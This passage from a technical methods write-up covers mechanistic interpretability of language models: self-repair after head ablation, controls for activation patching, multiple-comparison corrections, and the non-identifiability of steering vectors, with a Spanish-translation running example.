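The head makes the same direct contribution in both runs. The difference in the last row comes from how later components respond to the head's loss, so it doesn't show that steering relies on this head and prompting mostly doesn't.

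Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is a limited problem for finding circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out after partial repair, and only borderline components are misclassified. This is reasonable for a circuit in one run, but less reassuring for our comparison, where we interpret differences in effect size between two runs. Uneven repair can produce such a difference even for the most important head.

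In the prompted run, later heads can attend to the instruction again, which is an obvious source of extra repair. Rushing and Nanda also suggest that a signal for a task may stay in the residual stream until some head acts on it, so if we remove the first head that would act, a later one may do so instead. When they gave later backup heads the stream that the name-copying heads normally read, the backups started copying names too. A steering vector might leave a similar signal in the stream, so this kind of repair could occur in both runs.

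The results above suggest that a very large vector may weaken repair, though these studies did not test this. Vectors far above natural scale, such as those of Shih and colleagues, could push counterweights outside the range where Ahmad and colleagues tested their law. A counterweight there may hardly respond when we reset a head. The Qwen neuron's contribution changed by 2.36 between doses of +1 and −1, but by only 0.13 between −5 and −7.

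A steering vector's length alone doesn't determine how much it disturbs a compensating component, because a long vector may barely change the activation that component reads. But a long vector does reduce the compensation from normalization, which scales up what remains when removing a head shortens the stream. In the earlier normalization example, the stream's length is about 11 in the prompted run and 51 in the steered run, so removing a head that contributes 1 unit along the stream shortens it by 9% in the prompted run but only 2% in the steered run. Disturbing the compensating component and reducing the rescaling would both make the same head look more necessary under steering.

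### Checks for compensation

The simplest check is to measure each candidate head's direct and total effects in both runs, using the same pair of tokens. A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests compensation. If the direct effects match but the total effects don't, the runs differ in how later components respond to the head's output or its absence. We should also compare the head's outputs before normalization, because identical outputs can have different direct effects. In the example with lengths of 11 and 51, those effects would differ by a factor of almost five.

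To find where the repair comes from, we reset the head but hold later heads, MLPs and the final normalization at their values from before the reset, then unfreeze one group at a time. With everything frozen, the margin must fall by the direct effect, so that result only checks the code. If the drop in the margin shrinks from 3 to 2.6 when we unfreeze the normalization, and to 0.5 when we also unfreeze the MLPs, most of the repair comes from the MLPs. Frozen components can't use the head's output as they normally would, so a frozen result doesn't replace a measurement of the total effect.

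Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalization, patching single paths instead of whole components, and not replacing activations with zeros. When they replaced the output of one head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M with zeros, the normalization's rescaling amplified the remaining logits on every token they examined, compared with 91% of tokens when they used the head's output from other text.

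Once we suspect particular compensators, we can stop them all from responding by holding them at their values from before the reset while we reset the head. Resetting them to base instead would be misleading, because removing a component that lowers the margin raises the margin by itself. If the margin now falls by nearly the head's direct effect, we have probably found the components responsible for the repair. We should include suspects from both the prompted and steered runs, because a neuron that compensates in one context may not do so in another.

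The model's weights can help with the search. Ahmad and colleagues found that units tended to have steeper slopes when their input weights were more aligned with the core's output weights, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82. This alignment predicts only how the units rank by slope, and it can't distinguish counterweights from relays.

In Ahmad and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, a late head, L11H10, responded nonlinearly to the core of name-copying heads, and a straight line explained only 41% of the variance. L11H10 received its main input from the core through another head, L10H7, which was changing at the same time. When they set L10H7 to the same dose as the core, a straight line explained 97% of the variance, and L11H10's slope became almost four times as steep. Without this joint control, they would have underestimated how strongly L11H10 depends on the core.

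We can also replace the single reset with graded patches, as in the test for where an interaction arises, and record the direct effect of each suspected compensator at every step. If the direct effect changes steadily, the compensator responds in proportion to the patch and was probably active in the normal run. If it stays flat and then jumps, the compensator behaves more like a backup that switches on.

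To compare compensation in the two runs, we can measure the head's activation along one direction of its output and rescale it so that the base value is 0 and the prompted value is 1. If the activation is 1 in the base run, 3 in the prompted run and 17 in the steered run, the steered value on this scale is (17 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 8. Resetting the head to its base value then moves it by 1 unit in the prompted run and 8 in the steered run, so the two losses aren't comparable. We can make the patches equal in size by setting the head to 1 and then to 0 in both runs. If a compensating component responds with the same slope in both, the difference between the original resets may have come only from the difference in patch size.

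## Testing whether a transferred activation carries the right content

In most patches so far, the donor and recipient runs received the same input word. Suppose we copy a head's output from the prompted run on "dog" into the base run on "dog", and the model answers "perro". The head may have supplied a signal to use Spanish, the answer "perro" itself, or only a push away from English words. We change one thing about the patch at a time to find out which.

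### What each control rules out

Take the base run on "dog" as the recipient and five heads as the site. The main patch comes from a Spanish run on the same word. Each control changes the donor or the heads:

| Control | What it can supply | If it works as well as the main patch |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's own outputs | nothing new | the patching code has a bug |
| French run on "dog" | a change of language, but not Spanish | the patch mostly pushes away from English |
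| Spanish run on "house" | Spanish, but not "perro" | the heads carry the language |
| "Repeat this word: perro" | "perro", without any translation | the heads carry the answer |
| Spanish run on "dog", five random heads | the same donor's state, by other routes | the chosen heads are not special |

The Spanish run on "house" is the most informative donor here. Like Variengien and Winsor's patches between stories, it distinguishes a request that later layers still have to carry out, which would produce "perro", from a finished answer, which would produce "casa". We can build this control for a whole test set by shuffling the donors among the items, but we have to check that no item gets its own state back. *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) found that 13 of its 396 samples got their own state back because no other prompt had the same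 length, and it repeated the control on the remaining 383.

The steered controls work the same way. We add the Spanish vector to the plain input "house", or a French vector to "dog" at a strength that produces French equally often. Random-head controls are harder to interpret in a steered run, because a large vector in the residual stream changes the output of almost every head that reads it. Patching random heads may therefore transfer part of the effect from a steered donor and nothing from a prompted one.

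We can also change the recipient prompt. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) copied a state from a prompt that states a constraint into prompts where the constraint applies and prompts that lack it. The success rule, fixed in advance, required a patch to move the right answer's score relative to a tempting shortcut by more than 1 nat where the constraint applied and by at most 1 nat where it was absent. For a Spanish patch, "2 + 3 =" would be a suitable recipient of the second kind, since the digit is the same in both languages.

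A patch that raises the probability of "perro" from 0.1% to 0.3% adds 1.1 nats to its log-probability, but the model still gives its old answer, so we should also count how often the top answer changes. That count can mislead if a patch damages the output and leaves "perro" at 2% and "dog" at 1%, because "perro" then beats "dog" even though both are unlikely. *Test, then Route* (2026) counts a changed answer only if the two candidates together keep a probability of at least 0.30, and it also reports a recovery score.

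### Heads that matter but do not transfer a computation

A head can pass the usual tests and still fail these controls. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studied questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times in Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Quirke looked for heads whose removal hurt performance on one kind of question more than on the others, and tested whether a simple classifier could identify the type of question from their outputs and whether restoring those outputs restored performance. Finally, Quirke copied the outputs between matched prompts that asked for different operations, such as finding the time some hours after or before a given time.

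The clearest case is Qwen answering questions about clock times. Removing five attention heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats on these questions and by at most 0.486 nats on other kinds. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% at the answer's tokens. We would expect this if the head carried information to later layers about which operation to perform.

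Copying that head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by 1.209. But a control donor prompt with the same operation as the recipient and a different surface form raised it by 1.338. Impossible answers in the same format also became more likely. The patch had transferred general features of the donor prompt. The head, L0H0, is in the first layer and reads token vectors that no earlier layer has processed, so its output unsurprisingly depends heavily on the wording.

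Quirke's main comparison includes eight heads or sets of heads whose damage could mostly be repaired at the prompt's tokens. None of them transferred an operation. In three cases the controls also changed the scores, and in the other five the patch had almost no effect or lowered the donor answer's score.

Another Qwen head carried information about comparisons such as "largest" and "smallest". Adding this signal at a later layer raised the log-probability of the donor's answer by up to 0.222, and the effect grew steadily as the signal was strengthened. But it changed none of the answers on ten prompts where the model was close to undecided. An effect that grows steadily with the strength of a patch is therefore not enough to show that the patch transfers a computation.

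Quirke tested whether the method could have detected a transfer, using a function vector for a comparison task. In a prompt that left the task open, the vector raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80%. When the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite comparison, success stayed at 0%. A small transformer trained on addition and subtraction gave a more encouraging result, but only in one of three training runs. In that run, adding the average difference between the two operations' states raised success from 4% to 94% when an explicit cue called for the other operation, compared with 33% for the best control of equal size.

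This matters for our comparison because the base run leaves the language open, whereas the conflict test requires a Spanish state to override a French instruction. A state may pass the first test and fail the second only because the instruction is stronger. Quirke's negative results are also limited because the full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, each type had 25 questions, and the head patches had no confidence intervals.

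### A rule that transfers between different tokens

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) gives clearer evidence of transfer. The model sees patterns of three arbitrary tokens and has to complete a new one. Under the ABA rule the last token repeats the first, and under ABB it repeats the second. Yang and colleagues had already identified three groups of heads for this task. Abstraction heads represent tokens by their role in the pattern, induction heads predict the next role, and retrieval heads fetch the token that fills it.

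Gemma 2 2B followed the ABA rule on 16.5% of prompts after one example, and on about 99% after ten. Wessel copied head outputs from ten-example prompts into one-example prompts, using 200 pairs per rule:

| Heads patched | Accuracy on ABA |
|---|---|
| None | 16.5% |
| All three groups | 87.5% |
| Induction heads | 70.5% |
| Induction heads, donor with the same rule but other tokens | 54.0% |
| Retrieval heads | 67.0% |
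| Equal number of random heads | 9.0% |

Wessel concludes that the full effect depends on the earlier rule computation, not just on inserting the answer, because patching the retrieval heads alone reached only 67%. This argument is weaker than it looks because the full patch also overwrites the retrieval heads, so the other patched heads can't act through them. The additional 20.5 points must come through some other route, which the experiment doesn't identify.

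The donor with different tokens gives better evidence because it can't contain the right answer. It preserved (54.0 − 16.5)/(70.5 − 16.5), or 69%, of the gain from the induction heads, so most of what these heads carried was the rule, and a smaller part was tied to the particular tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, both donors brought accuracy to 83%. Patching random heads raised Llama's accuracy from 59.5% to 66.5% but lowered Gemma's. A gain should therefore be compared with the gain from random heads as well as with the unpatched run.

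The donor's rule also often determined Gemma's answer when the recipient contained no examples. Given the same two tokens, the model repeated the first on 56% of prompts after a patch from an ABA run, and the second on 72.5% after a patch from an ABB run. Without a patch, it repeated the first on 1% and the second on 7.5%.

Wessel then steered the model with a function vector made from 29 heads on ten-example prompts. Adding this vector to prompts without examples, at 25 times its original size, raised ABA accuracy from 1% to 86%. At its original size, the vector raised accuracy to only 2%, and a random vector of the enlarged size gave 0%. Setting the induction heads to zero lowered accuracy under steering to 65%, and setting the retrieval heads to zero instead lowered it to 13%.

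This is close to the comparison we want, since steering depended on heads that also carry the effect of demonstrations. But the prompted and steered runs were not matched on behavior. The retrieval heads may also be needed to copy any token, whatever the rule. Removing them on a copying task without a rule would show how general their role is.

### An ambiguous result on emotions

Patches can also succeed when the donor has a different target. In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) asked models to choose among eight emotions for a short text. Some texts contained emotion words, and others only described a situation, such as a table set for two with one plate untouched. Keeman copied states from runs on the first kind of text into runs on the second. At the best layer in each of three models, patches succeeded on 7 of 8 pairs when the two texts had the same emotion and on all 17 pairs when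 the emotions differed.

Keeman concludes that the patch carries a signal that a text is emotionally significant, and that the model then identifies the emotion from the recipient's own text. The patch would then transfer the emotion's intensity but not its identity. However, the paper counts a patch as successful if it shifts the answer toward the donor's emotion. If a patch from a text about rage moves the answer for a text about grief toward rage, it carries the identity of the emotion. If Keeman were right, the patch would make "grief" more likely. The two success rates also differ because of a single failed pair, which had a 32% chance of falling among the 8 same-emotion pairs.

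Recording matches to the donor's answer and to the recipient's answer separately removes the ambiguity. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) did this in three 10-layer transformers, with pairs of inputs that differed in only one variable. After it patched the attention keys and values that carry this variable in one layer, 67.6% of answers matched the donor and 25.1% matched the recipient. Patching the full route transferred behavior when the donor differed in that variable, but not when it differed in either of the other two variables.

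### Reading the results for prompted and steered donors

The table applies these controls to three imaginary sets of heads. Each cell gives the percentage of items for the prompted donor and then for the steered one. "Dog" and "house" stand for many pairs of words, and the recipient is the base run on "dog" in every row except the last:

| Test | Answer counted | Output push | Shared component | Shared state |
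|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish donor, "dog" | "perro" | 46 / 49 | 81 / 78 | 83 / 80 |
| French donor, "dog" | "perro" | 37 / 41 | 4 / 3 | 5 / 4 |
| Spanish donor, "house" | "perro" | 44 / 47 | 6 / 5 | 75 / 71 |
| Spanish donor, "house" | "casa" | 2 / 3 | 69 / 66 | 4 / 5 |
| Spanish donor, "dog", random heads | "perro" | 40 / 45 | 3 / 6 | 4 / 7 |
| Spanish donor, "house", later translation heads held at base values | "perro" | 42 / 46 | 5 / 5 | 12 / 14 |
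| Full Spanish run with the chosen heads reset | "perro" | 88 / 86 | 14 / 17 | 11 / 15 |

In the output-push pattern, almost any donor and any heads produce the effect. Even a French donor often produces "perro", probably because the patch makes the English word less likely and "perro" was the runner-up. The effect doesn't depend on the later translation heads, and resetting the chosen heads barely changes it. Prompting and steering would then influence the output similarly, but there would be no evidence that this influence passes through a particular component in both.

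The shared-component pattern is specific to the chosen heads. Patching random heads doesn't reproduce it, and resetting the chosen heads stops the model from answering in Spanish in both runs. But patching in activations from a run that translated "house" makes the model answer "casa", so these heads carry a finished answer. The prompted and steered runs therefore share the last part of the computation, but may reach it in different ways.

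In the shared-state pattern, the same "house" donor produces "perro". The heads supply the language, and later heads apply it to the recipient's word. Holding those later heads at their base values stops the effect of both donors, which is the best evidence in the table that the two runs use the same later computation. Shih and colleagues used a stricter version of this idea in their state-tracking test, where the model applied a new move to an edited state.

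Results will often fall between these patterns, as they did for Gemma's induction heads. They may also differ between the prompted and steered donors. If the "house" donor gives "perro" on 75% of items when prompted but "casa" on 70% when steered, the same heads carry different content in the two runs. Even if the percentages match, the two states may not be interchangeable in a full run, so the swaps and the conflict test are still necessary.

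### Separating a real effect from a lucky site

A search over many sites will find some that score well by chance. Suppose no layer of a 32-layer model has any effect, and each recovery score has a standard error of 0.1. If the errors are independent, the highest-scoring layer will score about 0.2 on average. Neighboring layers usually have similar errors, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

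We should choose sites on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another, as with the steering strength. We should keep the strength at the value that matched the runs' behavior, because tuning it on the patching results might select the strength that makes the two runs look most alike internally.

We also need to correct for the number of sites. With 1,024 heads and a 5% threshold, about 51 would pass by chance even if none had an effect. Wessel used a permutation test to correct for this. In each of 5,000 rounds, the test randomly flips the sign of each prompt pair's scores, averages them for every head, and records the largest average. A head counts as significant only if its real average exceeds 95% of these maxima. This limits the chance of even one false positive among all heads to about 5%.

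The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the findings, but it can still change a conclusion. Keeman tested whether texts with the same emotion but different topics had similar internal states. Two of 48 tests gave p-values of 0.004 and 0.006, which look convincing individually, but both rose to 0.144 after correction.

We can compute confidence intervals by bootstrapping over prompts. We draw words at random with replacement, keeping all the runs and patches for each word together, then recompute the result. We repeat this perhaps 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Treating every patch as a separate observation would make the interval too narrow, because we learn little about "cat" from 192 patches on "dog".

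Testing more prompts doesn't help support a claim about models in general. *Represented Is Not Computed* gives a 95% interval of 42.7% to 81.1% for the share of answers that match the donor, but this interval is just the range across its three models.

A non-significant difference between the prompted and steered donors may only mean that we had too few items, so a claim that they are equal needs its own test. For example, Quirke found 0 successes in 32 attempts to redirect two-step calculations, which is still compatible with a true success rate of up to 10.9%. To test for equality, we can decide in advance that a difference of up to 10 percentage points in either direction is small enough to count as equal, then require the whole confidence interval for the difference to lie within that range.

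### Other wordings and other vectors

A test with one instruction and one vector has only one example each of prompting and steering. Wording can change a model's answers even when the meaning stays the same. In *Which Differences Matter?*, Lai, Yue and colleagues (2026) sent a decision service called Jev the same questions in three equivalent wordings, each twice. Its answers differed more between wordings than between repeats of the same text. We should therefore repeat the patches with several instructions, such as "Answer in Spanish" and "Give the Spanish word". If the model samples its answers, repeating each wording also shows how much of the variation is noise.

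The case for testing several vectors is stronger, because behavior doesn't determine a unique one. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, start from the effect of a small vector $v$ on the output logits $o$:

$$\Delta o \approx \alpha J v$$

Here $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the residual stream at the steering layer. If there is a direction $v_0$ with $Jv_0 = 0$, then

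$$J(v + v_0) = Jv + Jv_0 = Jv$$

so $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect on the output, to a first approximation. Any multiple of $v_0$ works too, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors. For patching, the problem is that $v_0$ can still change individual components, as long as their effects on the output cancel. Two vectors could produce the same answers and give different results when we patch the heads.

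One study compared two steering directions for each of five traits, including formality and politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. One was a difference-of-means vector, and the other was the direction along which the recorded activations varied most. Their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet classifier ratings of the steered texts differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations.

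But the experiments don't show that the outputs were the same. When Venkatesh and Kurapath added a perpendicular vector of equal length to Qwen's truthfulness vector, the logits moved by a distance of 118, slightly more than the 113 caused by the original vector. The classifiers evidently didn't detect large changes. Similar ratings for two vectors that point partly in opposite directions could also mean that neither changed the trait much.

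The derivation also holds only for small changes, whereas effective vectors can be many times natural scale. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimated the number of directions without effect from how much activations vary, but acknowledge that they did not verify that these are the directions where $Jv_0 = 0$. Steering along a direction in which activations vary little may still affect the output strongly.

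Even so, different vectors can produce the same behavior, so a result from one may not hold for the others. We can build several, such as a difference of means from each of two separate sets of prompts and a function vector, and match each to the prompted run's behavior. The circuits for Cheng and colleagues' three refusal vectors suggest that different vectors can rely on largely the same components. With three instructions and three vectors, we can compare nine prompted–steered pairs, using the three pairs of instructions and three pairs of vectors as baselines. If only one vector gives the shared-state pattern, the result applies to that vector and not to steering in general.
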